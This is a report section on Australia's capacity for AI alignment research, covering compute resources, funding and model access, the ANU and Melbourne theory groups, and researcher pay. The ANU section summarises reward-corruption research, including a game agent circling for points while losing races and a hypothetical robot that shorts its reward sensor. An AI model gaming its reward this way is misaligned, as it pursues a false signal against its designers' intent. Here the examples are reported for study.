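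Pawsey's Setonix has 768 AMD GPU cards, four to a server, according to *Setonix General Information*. The cards have plenty of memory, but most AI research software targets Nvidia's GPUs first and may need adapting to run on AMD's. Pawsey also has sixteen newer Nvidia GPUs, which it offers only through its quantum computing scheme.

Universities have more GPUs of their own than the two national centres have together. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet et al., 2025) covers eight universities and CSIRO, the national science agency, as of October 2024. The universities had 1,775 GPUs between them. Monash had 490 and Melbourne 408, mostly A100s, while the University of Western Australia had 38. CSIRO had another 444, all H100s, the generation after the A100. CSIRO is also working on alignment with the Australian AI Safety Institute (Weatherall,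 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*), so a university researcher who joined that work might get to use its GPUs.

Several universities have bought more since. Sydney has 24 H200s, which are newer still (Sydney Informatics Hub, *GPU Cluster*). Monash committed A$60 million to a system called MAVERIC (Information Age, *Australian universities turn to AI supercomputers*). Each of its racks can hold 72 GPUs that work as one, though Monash designed the system largely for sensitive data (Monash University, *About MAVERIC compute platform*). La Trobe also has 24 H200s, for medical research. At the end of 2025, the University of Queensland was preparing to expand its cluster (University of Queensland, *UQ supercomputer to deploy some of the world’s most powerful GPUs*, 2025).

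The next table gives the fewest servers that could hold the 70-billion-parameter model, before activations.

| System | GPU memory per server | Servers to run the model | Servers to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadi's V100s | at most 128 GB | 2 | 9 |
| Setonix's AMD cards | 512 GB | 1 | 3 |
| Adelaide's A100s | 160 GB | 1 | 7 |
| Sydney's H200s | 1,128 GB | 1 | 1, with 8 GB to spare |
| MAVERIC, one full rack | 13.5 TB | 1 | 1 |

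Several cities therefore have the hardware for white-box work on a model of this size. But running a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take two of Sydney's three servers, and training all of its parameters would need more memory than a full MAVERIC rack has.

Getting time on the national machines is a bigger obstacle than their size. The largest allocations come from an annual merit scheme. The 2026 round drew 245 applications for a total of 2.2 billion compute hours, nearly three times the scheme's share of the two machines, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. Applications for 2027 closed on 2 October, and results are due on 18 December. In a response to a federal survey on research infrastructure, Muyang Li (2025) described the national facilities as insufficient for AI research, citing long queues and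 the small share of requested computing time that is approved.

Even the smaller awards provide enough compute for a lot of alignment work. NCI charges 36 service units an hour for a V100, according to Chen's (2024) guide to Gadi. The merit scheme's minimum award, according to the University of Wollongong's *Research computing and systems*, is a million units a year, enough to run three V100s all year. A simpler scheme, open to single investigators and early-career researchers, gives 200,000 units a quarter. That covers about 5,600 V100-hours, enough to run the activation experiment nearly 180 times.

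Universities also divide their own shares of Gadi. Monash gives up to 600,000 units per request and encourages research students to apply, according to Monash eResearch's *Monash NCI Scheme*. Other shares are small. UTS has about 0.25% of the machine for the whole university.

Gadi's rules make some experiments awkward. A job can run for at most 48 hours unless NCI grants an exception, so a longer training run has to save its progress and restart. Sydney Informatics Hub's *Working within walltime limits* shows how to split a 60-hour run in two with a few extra lines of code. The lack of internet access on Gadi's compute servers is a bigger nuisance for alignment research, because many experiments use a commercial model to grade another model's answers. On Gadi, the researcher would have to save the answers and grade them somewhere else, or move the work to NCI's cloud service, which has internet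 access and no fixed time limit.

Researchers can also rent GPUs. Startup Daily puts the price of an H200 at roughly A$15 an hour. At that rate, the A$77,800 left in a grant the size of Sydney's would pay for eight H200s for 27 days, which is enough for many white-box experiments if the group spends none of that money on conferences. Buying a server with eight H200s would cost around A$500,000, more than two-thirds of the whole grant.

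### Whether a lack of compute explains the missing groups

Britain's public machines are far larger. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 from Intel, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026). The British government plans to expand the pair twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI alone has 45 times as many chips as NCI has next-generation GPUs, though Britain's population is about two and a half times Australia's. Rohl similarly compared Australia with Singapore, which has just opened a centre with 1,500 GPUs, and South Korea, which has bought 8,500.

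The difference matters most for training from scratch, which takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If NCI's 120 newer GPUs perform like H100s at 40% of their top speed, they would need about four years to repeat that training run, assuming no one else used them. Isambard-AI would need about a month. Today's frontier models take far more computing than Llama 3 did, so British academics can't train models near the frontier either.

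This gap does not easily explain why Australia has so few alignment groups, because the British machines are so new. Neither was fully operational in mid-2024, and researchers got full use of Isambard-AI only in July 2025. Any British alignment group founded before mid-2024 therefore started without them.

A shortage of GPUs probably does not explain why Australia lacks alignment groups in particular. The shortage affects every kind of AI research, and Australia keeps up with Canada and Britain in the other kinds. It probably hurts alignment less than computer vision or language processing, because so much alignment work is theory or runs on a company's hardware. Researchers who want to study the largest open-weight models may be an exception, since they would find that easier in Britain than in Australia.

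Compute could become a bigger obstacle in the next few years. Pawsey will support Setonix only until 2028, and the federal government has not committed money to replace it. Pawsey's chief executive, Mark Stickells, told the parliamentary committee that a replacement would cost four to five times as much as the original. Setonix cost A$48 million, so that would be roughly A$190 million to A$240 million. The two centres also expect current funding to buy only a smaller successor to Gadi. However, NCI won A$32.2 million for a national AI computing service, the second-largest of 28 grants in the Australian Government Department of Education's *NCRIS Funding Announcement*. The government is also considering whether to make data-centre companies reserve some capacity for research.

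### Credits, agreements and access from overseas

AI companies can support experiments by giving researchers free credits for their paid interfaces. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has done this in Australia, though not for alignment. It says it has awarded A$3 million in credits to four institutions. Medical researchers at ANU and the Garvan Institute will use theirs for genomics, and the Murdoch Children's Research Institute will look for treatments for childhood heart disease. The ANU School of Computing's share, worth A$500,000, is for coursework, according to ANU (2026).

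None of the projects that Anthropic names is about safety. A safety project is most likely at the Curtin Institute for Data Science, which can spend its credits on research in subjects from law to engineering. The credits would certainly be large enough, since ANU's teaching credits alone are worth more than six times what the Sydney-sized grant has left for computing and everything else. But credits pay only for use of the model, so researchers would still have no access to its weights.

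Along with the credits, Anthropic announced a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government that is more relevant to alignment. The company agrees to share its findings on models' capabilities and risks with the Australian AI Safety Institute, to test models jointly with the institute, and to "collaborate on research with Australian academic institutions". The announcement includes no project or budget for the academic collaboration, so its value to a university group is still unknown.

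In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a paper for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Hannah Merchant (2026) argues for stronger agreements. She explains that only the United States and China develop frontier models, and that Australia can't realistically build its own or rely on China's. Australia therefore depends on American companies and the American government, either of which can cut it off. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos Preview model to the US government and a few mostly American firms. In June 2026 a US government directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, and the company then suspended access for everyone. A doctoral student halfway through an experiment on either model would have had to stop.

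Merchant wants Australia to negotiate access before the next such disruption, through a treaty-like technology deal with Washington, agreements with each of the leading companies, and conditions on the American data centres that Australia approves. In return, Australia could offer processed minerals, sites for training frontier models, and help testing models for national-security risks. She wants Australians to get the same models as Americans, at the same time.

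This would protect experiments that use a paid interface, and it is reasonable for a government to seek. It would do less for alignment research than for defence or business, because the terms Merchant proposes are for government agencies and commercial customers. American customers can query a model but don't get its weights, so parity with them would give Australians only the right to query. Merchant would also limit the Australian AI Safety Institute to national-security testing, which could make it a less useful partner for academics who study alignment. Canberra could seek research access in the same negotiations, but it would have to ask for it specifically.

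### How far open-weight models remove the problem

Researchers can often look inside a capable open-weight model without anyone's permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a wider gap for cybersecurity skills.

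Alignment researchers rarely need a frontier model. Merchant discounts open-weight models because they trail the frontier, which makes sense for her purposes, since a country defending its networks needs a model as good as the attacker's. But someone who studies how a model represents that it is being tested needs only a model capable enough to notice the test, and one from three or six months ago will usually do. The ARC takes a year to assess a Discovery Project. If the gap between open-weight and closed models stays as it is, open-weight models will overtake the best closed model that existed when the applicant wrote the proposal before that year is over.

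However, the gap is measured in test scores, and two models with equal scores may have been trained quite differently and may misbehave in different ways. The open-weight models closest to the frontier are also usually very large, so a group may need most of a university's newest cluster to use one, even though it doesn't need permission. Companies could also stop releasing these models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

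Researchers might also want more than the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included a full account of the training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these from fully open models, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2, whose makers also release the training data and code. Researchers can use fully open models to trace a behaviour back to the training that produced it.

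Some alignment research still requires a developer's cooperation. An outsider can test whether a closed model such as Claude or GPT gives honest answers, but can't check those answers against the model's internal activations. Studying how goals form during the largest training runs requires the developer to share copies of the model saved during training and the rewards it received. Researchers can do the same study at a smaller scale with fully open models, but the results may not carry over. They also need the company's help to examine a model before its release, a version without safety training, or the system the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

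The companies have begun to allow some of this for specialist evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of the five agreements is with a university.

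A university group would find such an arrangement awkward. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask its assessors to delay publication, which is a serious problem for a student with three years to finish a thesis. The evaluators also have full-time staff who specialise in testing frontier models. An Australian group could ask Anthropic for a similar arrangement under the memorandum's promise of academic research, but it would have a much better case if it already had several people working on alignment.

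## What happened to the groups at ANU and Melbourne

Two Australian universities have had groups working on theory related to alignment. Marcus Hutter led one at ANU until 2019, when he took a job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Daniel Murfet led the other at Melbourne until early 2025, when he left for a non-profit. Neither group's work needed much computing power, so their histories help test the explanations based on funding and computing power.

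### Hutter's group at ANU

Hutter trained as a physicist and came to ANU in 2006 from a Swiss AI institute. He studies universal artificial intelligence, a mathematical account of what a perfectly intelligent agent would do. Central to it is AIXI, an idealised agent that starts knowing nothing about its surroundings. It chooses actions, receives observations and rewards, and treats every environment a computer could simulate as a possible explanation of what it has seen.

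AIXI needs a rule for how seriously to take each explanation. As Hutter sets it out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), each environment is a computer program q with a starting weight of

2^(−ℓ(q)),

where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its experience. For each possible course of action, it then averages the total future reward across the remaining programs, using these weights, and it takes the action with the highest average. It explores without any separate instruction to do so, because finding out which environment it is in usually brings more reward later.

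Another agent may do better than AIXI in a given environment, but according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), none has a higher expected reward under this weighting. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful for safety research because its failures don't come from a lack of intelligence. If a proof shows that AIXI would behave badly, the fault probably lies in its goal or in the signals it receives, and making the agent smarter won't help.

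The ANU group studied one such fault with colleagues at DeepMind. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good behaviour, but the reward signal can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that scored highly in a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. It also describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. These errors don't average out over time as random errors do, because the reward is wrong in the same direction every time.

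In their model, each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent receives only the observed one. They prove that if any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can be relied on to do well. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. An agent that collects 90 units of true reward over 100 steps in one world therefore collects 10 in the other, and it can't distinguish between the two. In the same way, the robot can't determine whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

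An agent's regret is how far its true reward falls short of what it could have earned by knowing the world in advance. In the worst case, every agent's regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Even if the designers can guarantee that certain states are free of corruption and can limit the number of corrupt ones, an agent that reasons carefully about possible corruption may still have nearly the maximum regret.

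Everitt and colleagues found two partial remedies. Designers can let the agent learn about a state's reward from another source, such as a human supervisor or stories about human behaviour, so that the robot can find out about the shower without standing in it. They can also have the agent choose at random among states with high enough rewards, instead of seeking the highest. This helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. The paper includes a few simple experiments, but most of it is mathematics that a researcher could do by hand.

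A year later the group surveyed the field in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018). The review covers forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks), the problems it might cause, proposed designs and public policy. A diagram of the connections between nine research agendas includes ANU's alongside those of DeepMind, OpenAI and specialist centres at Oxford and Berkeley. ANU's topics were corrupted rewards and data, systems that modify themselves, decision theory, and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it).

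All three authors were at ANU and worked out its agenda from its recent papers, so the diagram is weak evidence of the group's standing. The corrupted-reward paper is better evidence, because three of its five authors worked at DeepMind. But safety was only part of the group's work. Most of the papers from 2017 to 2019 listed in ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* are about other questions in reinforcement learning, such as how an agent should explore and when a learning method settles on the right answer. Even at its height, the group might have failed a strict test that requires alignment to be the main stated subject.

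### What remained at ANU

Hutter's group at ANU began to shrink before he left. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* lists PhD scholarships and a postdoc position as "postponed" in its news for 2018, and his move to DeepMind in its news for 2019. The group seems to have had money at some point, since *One Research Fellow Position Available at RSCS@ANU*, his advertisement for a postdoc in his Intelligent Agents team, mentions "funding from multiple sources". An earlier advertisement in ILLC's *News and Events* offered two years in the same team, with a possible extension of one or two more.

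ANU was also expanding its work on AI. Thiebaux (2019), in *Multiple positions*, announced a project called Humanising Machine Intelligence, which was recruiting eight academics, three of them for Hutter's school. Hutter was one of its ten chief investigators, and the announcement encouraged specialists in artificial general intelligence and reinforcement learning to apply. The project was about ethics in the design of AI systems, but an alignment theorist could have applied, so ANU had posts that might have added to Hutter's group in the year he left.

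He is now an honorary professor at ANU, which gives him little power to build a research group. In *Available Jobs and Student Projects*, he writes that he "can't hire new people" and can co-supervise new PhD students only in exceptional circumstances.

Hutter has continued his research on safety. dblp's *Marcus Hutter*, a bibliography that lists ANU as a former affiliation, includes a 2025 paper with Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on restraining agents trained by reinforcement learning. He also wrote a paper that year with Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo in Canada. Hutter can still supply ideas and co-author papers from London, but a student who wants to do a doctorate on those ideas in Canberra needs a supervisor there. ANU's *Intelligent Systems* describes a present research cluster that covers vision, language, robotics and machine learning, and mentions safety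 only among the cluster's connections with the rest of the university. On this evidence, ANU fails the strict test.

### Murfet's group at Melbourne

Murfet spent most of his career on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. He turned to AI through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years. In episode 31 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2024), Murfet explains why neural networks need a theory of their own. Classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters changes the model, which is often false for neural networks. For example, doubling the parameters that feed into a common type of neuron and halving those applied to its output leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

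The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much of this freedom a network has near a particular setting of its parameters, and a lower λ means a simpler solution. In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the parameters makes the network's predictions worse. With ten such directions, λ is 5, but if changing the parameters along two of them had no effect, λ would be 4.

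Watanabe's free-energy formula describes how learning trades simplicity against accuracy. Without its smaller terms, it is

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are), and log is the natural logarithm. Bayesian learning, which updates the probability of each parameter setting as data arrive, favours the region with the lowest F.

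Suppose a simple solution has λ = 4, and a more complex one has λ = 5 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. With 100 examples, the complex solution lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by 4.6, so the simple one is favored. With 1,000 examples, it lowers the first term by 10 and raises the second by 6.9, so the complex one is favored. The switch happens at about 650 examples. Learning should therefore proceed in jumps from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

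The Melbourne group first tested this on a tiny network that squeezes six features into two dimensions, typically arranging them as the corners of a regular polygon. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving from a pentagon to a hexagon raises λ from 7 to 8.5 and cuts the loss by about 30%. The group found the predicted jump in Bayesian learning. Ordinary training followed a similar pattern, with drops in loss coinciding with rises in λ, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because it applies only to Bayesian learning.

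In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a language model with about 3 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 48 MB before activations, a tiny fraction of one GPU's memory. At many points during training, they estimated λ by measuring how much the loss rose at slightly different parameters. They marked the end of a stage wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure at the same points.

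| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | To use word order and predict common short phrases |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | To look back at the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | To spot a sequence it has already seen in the text and continue it |
| 5 | After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the team could identify |

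The loss curve alone barely shows these stages. Similar ones appeared when the team repeated the training from different starting points, and a smaller model trained on a regression problem also developed in stages. The experiment shows that changes in λ coincide with changes in the model, but not that one causes the other. Also, λ fell during stage 3, although it should rise according to the usual account of learning in jumps. Hoogland and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

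The connection with alignment is indirect. Developers align a model largely by adding examples of good behaviour to its training. Murfet told AXRP that a model may learn these examples less deeply than general patterns such as arithmetic or planning, and that the shallower patterns may break first when circumstances change. The model would then keep its abilities but lose its good behaviour. If researchers could see how deeply a model had learned each pattern, they might catch the problem before release. Murfet also said nobody yet knew whether the theory's sudden jumps mattered in very large models.

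Later work suggests that the stages are useful for more than description. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks how different kinds of text affect the model's parts during the same stages. *Patterning* (2026) reports that giving some training examples more weight can speed up or delay the formation of the structure that appeared in stages 3 and 4 of the earlier model. This gives researchers modest control over what a small model learns and when.

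### How the Melbourne work moved to Timaeus

When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London, asked Murfet what singular learning theory could contribute to alignment, Murfet first answered that it wasn't useful. He changed his mind as he read more about the problem and saw how quickly AI was improving. In May 2024 he told the AXRP podcast that "most of my research work is now motivated by applications to alignment".

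In October 2023 Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel and two others launched Timaeus, a non-profit for alignment research, with Murfet as research director. Its US$142,000 grant came through Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, and was less than a third the size of Tongliang Liu's grant at Sydney. Murfet kept his Melbourne post. The launch announcement listed five Melbourne PhD students and Susan Wei, a statistician in his school, among its collaborators. Melbourne probably had a dedicated group for a year or two, since Murfet was working mainly on alignment and several students were working with him, but it is unclear whether the group had funding for several years.

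Part of the work was already happening outside the university. Jesse Hoogland and George Wang, both of Timaeus, led the experiments in the 2024 paper, while Murfet coordinated the project and contributed the original idea of dividing training into stages based on changes in λ. The acknowledgements list free computing from Google, a fellowship, private sponsors and the philanthropic fund Lightspeed Grants, but no ARC grant.

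The two senior researchers then left Melbourne within a few months of each other. Wei writes in *Susan Wei* that she started as an associate professor at Monash in December 2024. Murfet left in early 2025. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile for the alignment research training programme MATS, he writes that he "left academia to direct research at Timaeus on AI safety".

Melbourne still has people who know the subject. The Future of Life Institute's page *Zachary Furman* lists him at the university and says he uses singular learning theory to study how training data shape a model. He was an independent researcher when Timaeus launched, so he seems to have moved towards the university while its leaders were leaving. He also helped develop the method for estimating λ in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). But there is no sign that anyone has replaced Murfet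 as chief investigator, so Melbourne probably fails the strict test too. That would leave no dedicated groups at the nine universities in the original count.

Wei is the most obvious person to start another group. She works on singular learning theory, has a senior post at Monash, in the same city, and has held a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, the ARC's fellowship for junior researchers. However, she describes her field as statistical machine learning and doesn't mention safety, and her post is in a department of econometrics and business statistics. Monash has gained expertise that an alignment group could use, but it doesn't have such a group yet.

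### The 2025 programme in Sydney

The two lines of research came together in November 2025, when Murfet, Wei and Geordie Williamson ran their six-week programme at the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. The talks listed in the institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* show that much of the old groups' expertise was still available. Hutter gave two lectures on AIXI, and Murfet chaired a discussion with him and Wyeth. Wei spoke, as did Will Troiani and Rohan Hitchcock, two of the five PhD students from the Timaeus announcement. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, gave seven talks, and Chris Olah described the work of his interpretability team at Anthropic.

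One purpose of the programme was to help mathematicians who wanted to contribute to AI safety but didn't know where to begin, and it may well have done that. But it ended on 12 December, and a mathematician who became interested during the programme would still have needed a job or a supervisor afterwards.

The programme's page lists Murfet at the University of Melbourne, several months after he said he had left academia. He may have kept an honorary title, as Hutter did at ANU, or the entry may have been out of date. So an affiliation on a conference page is poor evidence that a university still has a group, and anyone relying on such pages would probably overcount Australian groups.

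### Where the students went

Graduates of the ANU group mostly went to AI companies. Several left before Hutter did, so his departure can't have caused theirs. The table also includes some researchers who worked with the groups as master's students or co-authors.

| Person | Connection | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Tor Lattimore | Doctorate at ANU | DeepMind |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate at ANU | DeepMind, OpenAI, then Anthropic |
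| Tom Everitt | Doctorate at ANU | DeepMind |
| Elliot Catt | Doctorate at ANU | DeepMind |
| Michael Cohen | Hutter's co-author from 2019 | Oxford, then Berkeley |
| Edmund Lau | Doctorate at Melbourne | UK AI Security Institute |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Master's at Melbourne | Cambridge, Timaeus and Oxford |
| Liam Carroll | Master's at Melbourne | Gradient Institute, Australia |

The Australian training was evidently good enough for the best-known employers in the field. Leike, who went furthest in alignment, jointly led a large team at OpenAI working on the control of AI systems smarter than people, and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

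Only Carroll has a later job in Australia. After his master's, he worked independently on a grant from Lightspeed. He now researches AI safety at the Gradient Institute, a non-profit, and Timaeus partly funds his work, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*. Timaeus, a non-profit that grew partly out of a Melbourne group, is therefore helping to keep one of that group's former students in the country, though not at a university.

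The table probably exaggerates the losses, because people who join DeepMind or a government institute are easy to trace, while a graduate who went to a bank in Sydney or a teaching job in Perth might leave no obvious record. Still, none of these eight people is known to have started an alignment group at an Australian university. They were the most likely candidates because they knew the subject and already had Australian colleagues.

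### Why the leaders left

Neither leader has fully explained his departure in public. Hutter's website lists his move to DeepMind but gives no reason for it. In his statement, Murfet says what he left to do, but not why he didn't do it at Melbourne. On Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Embryology of AI*, the host mentioned that Murfet had given up a tenured professorship, and Murfet responded by explaining how Timaeus got its name. His tenure does at least show that he didn't leave because his job was insecure.

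He has said more about why he changed subjects. He had thought of mathematics as a long collective effort in which he might bring one discovery forward by a few decades. He told AXRP that this view became hard to sustain once he expected AI systems to do the same work in seconds for a few cents' worth of electricity. The interview is good evidence of why he turned to alignment, but it doesn't explain why he left the university, since he was still working there at the time.

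Timaeus may have attracted him because it could hire quickly. Its founders began planning in June 2023, and by the October launch they had money and were taking on research assistants. An ARC application takes about a year and usually fails. The job may also have appealed to him because a full-time research director has no undergraduate courses to teach. Hutter had friends at DeepMind. Shane Legg, a co-founder, had been his doctoral student in Switzerland, and several of his ANU students already worked there. Pay and the shortage of academic posts are also plausible reasons, but all of these are inferences from the circumstances.

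The evidence on funding is just as ambiguous. Hutter may have postponed the 2018 positions because the funding fell through, or because he was thinking of leaving and didn't want to recruit people he might soon leave behind. At Melbourne, one paper's acknowledgements list no ARC grant, but Murfet may have applied for one and been rejected, held one for other work, or never applied.

A lack of compute did not stop either group from working, because both needed little. Timaeus has since applied its methods to models with 7 billion parameters, but even training a model of that size takes only about 112 GB of memory before activations, which would fit on two of Melbourne's GPUs. Better computing might have helped attract Hutter to DeepMind, but he has not said so.

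The groups could not outlast their leaders because each depended on a single chief investigator. If each senior researcher has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, a group with one leader has only a 35% chance of keeping that person for ten years. With two leaders who decide independently, the chance that at least one stays rises to 58%, and with three it is 72%. Wei could have been the second leader at Melbourne, but she had moved to Monash just before Murfet left.

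## Jobs, pay and training for alignment researchers

To replace Hutter or Murfet, an Australian university would need someone who had stayed in academia long enough to lead a group. A student who finished an honours degree (a bachelor's degree plus a year of mostly research) in 2025 and started a doctorate in 2026 is probably seven or eight years away from a first permanent academic post, and other employers may want to hire them well before then.

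### From honours to a lectureship

The doctorate takes three to four years, on a stipend that is tax-free for full-time students. The government's minimum for 2026 is A$34,315, and universities can use its scholarship money to pay up to A$53,608, according to the Department of Education's *Research Training Program*. UTS, for example, offers A$40,500, according to its *Australian Government Research Training Program Stipend*. The average across the Group of Eight, Australia's leading research universities, is about A$39,000, according to MGA's *Monash Stipend Policy Briefing July 2026*. MGA, Monash's graduate student association, wants Monash to raise its stipend to at least that level and argues that the present rate puts off talented applicants.

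The Australian Research Council's *2026 ARC Salary and Stipend Rates* (2025) lists a stipend of A$34,338 for a student on a Discovery Project and A$41,555 for one in a Centre of Excellence. The ARC has funded centres in quantum physics but none in alignment, so a mathematics graduate choosing between the two subjects could earn 21% more in quantum physics. A national research review this year recommended stipends of A$50,000 in six priority fields, including technology, according to *Media Releases* from CAPA, which represents postgraduate students. Alignment would presumably count as technology.

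Researchers move to fixed-term contracts after the doctorate. In early 2025 Melbourne advertised an 18-month post in AI reliability, in collaboration with the government's defence science agency (University of Melbourne's *Research Fellow, AI Reliability*). Later that year Adelaide advertised four two-year posts at its Responsible AI Research Centre, paying A$114,917 to A$135,932 (University of Adelaide's *4x Postdoctoral Research Fellow B*). Two such contracts would take the student to about 2033.

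Since July, the minimum salary at UNSW for an academic with a doctorate has been A$118,467, according to UNSW's *Academic staff*. Adding the 30% that the ARC allows for on-costs brings the cost of a postdoc to about A$154,000 a year, 10% more than the round figure assumed earlier for the Sydney grant. The ARC's Laureate Fellowships, which go to senior researchers, provide only A$126,886 for a postdoc, including on-costs. Universities can top up the salary, but not with ARC money, so a group leader may need the university's financial support even after winning a grant.

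The first permanent post is usually a lectureship, which pays A$133,065 to A$156,864 at UNSW.

### What other employers pay

The student could leave after honours, after the doctorate or between contracts. Anthropic requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience for its San Francisco post *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. It also wants significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, so a new honours graduate would rarely qualify, but a graduate with a few years in industry might.

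The UK AI Security Institute's advertisement for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, doesn't list a doctorate among its requirements either. The job is on a team that studies test awareness and other ways models become harder to oversee. The institute asks for a record of relevant work, which can include blog posts, and mentions MATS as useful training. It can hire people of any nationality.

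The table converts overseas pay at the annual average rates in the ATO's *Foreign exchange rates for the financial year ending 30 June 2026* (2026), when one Australian dollar was worth 67.85 US cents or 50.56 British pence.

| Position | Pay in local currency | Pay in Australian dollars |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student, government minimum | | 34,315 |
| Postdoc, UNSW | | 118,467–126,711 |
| Lecturer, UNSW | | 133,065–156,864 |
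| Senior lecturer, UNSW | | 161,619–185,422 |
| Safety non-profits, early 2025 | US$70,000–180,000 | 103,000–265,000 |
| Researcher, UK AI Security Institute | £85,000–95,000 | 168,000–188,000 |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic, London | £250,000–270,000 | 494,000–534,000 |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic, San Francisco | US$350,000–500,000 | 516,000–737,000 |

The London figure comes from a job board's copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026). The non-profit figures are the weakest, because they are older and none is for a research post. The jobs range from an operations role at the Center for AI Safety to a data product lead at Epoch AI. Kyriacos collected these figures in *Year 2 Funding Proposal* to justify his own salary.

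Before tax, one year's salary at the bottom of Anthropic's San Francisco range is more than the total from three and a half years on the minimum stipend and three years as a UNSW postdoc. It is also more than twice the A$247,295 that a full professor at UNSW earns, and Anthropic offers equity as well.

The British institute pays about the same as UNSW pays a senior lecturer, and London is expensive, so salary alone is a weak reason to move there. But a researcher could reach that salary years sooner at the institute, because it hires people at many levels of experience. It also offers access to several unreleased frontier models and plenty of computing power, and these may well matter more to an alignment researcher than the pay.

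Companies also recruit researchers in computer vision and language processing, yet Australian universities publish about as much AI research per person as British and Canadian universities, which compete with the same San Francisco salaries. Pay therefore can't explain much of the difference between alignment and other AI subjects, or between Australia and Canada. The pay gap probably hurts alignment more because a vision researcher who wants to stay in Australia can join an existing group, while an alignment researcher would probably have to start one.

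### Vacancies at Australian universities

In the year to December 2026, at least two Australian lectureships included safety among their research topics, but none is known to have been mainly about alignment. Universities take down most advertisements after they close, so this count may omit relevant posts.

One of the two vacancies, UNSW's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer*, was in cybersecurity and AI security, with AI safety as a possible research area. The other, at Monash University, was for a lecturer in large language models and agentic AI, with topics including planning, memory, tool use, safety and evaluation. Monash attributed the vacancy to its success in the latest round of the ARC's early-career fellowships, which suggests that ARC awards can affect hiring beyond the projects they fund.

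An alignment researcher could have applied for either job and later built a group, but specialists in security or language processing would have had an advantage because the selection panels wanted people who could teach and publish in those subjects. Adelaide's four postdoc positions were in responsible AI and closed in September 2025, just outside the year.

The new Australian AI Safety Institute is another possible employer. Good Ancestors, an Australian non-profit, encouraged people who had worked only with open-weight models to apply in the institute's first hiring round.

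### Learning alignment without a supervisor

A doctoral student needs a supervisor, and a university without an alignment group may have nobody suitable. Supervision also limits how quickly a field can grow. A supervisor with two students at a time, each taking three and a half years, produces only four graduates in seven years.

A student interested in alignment could work in a neighbouring field, for example on jailbreaks with Liu or singular learning theory with Wei. That would be good training in machine learning or mathematics. But the student would have to learn elsewhere which alignment problems are worth working on, and might have to choose a thesis topic that fits the supervisor's grants.

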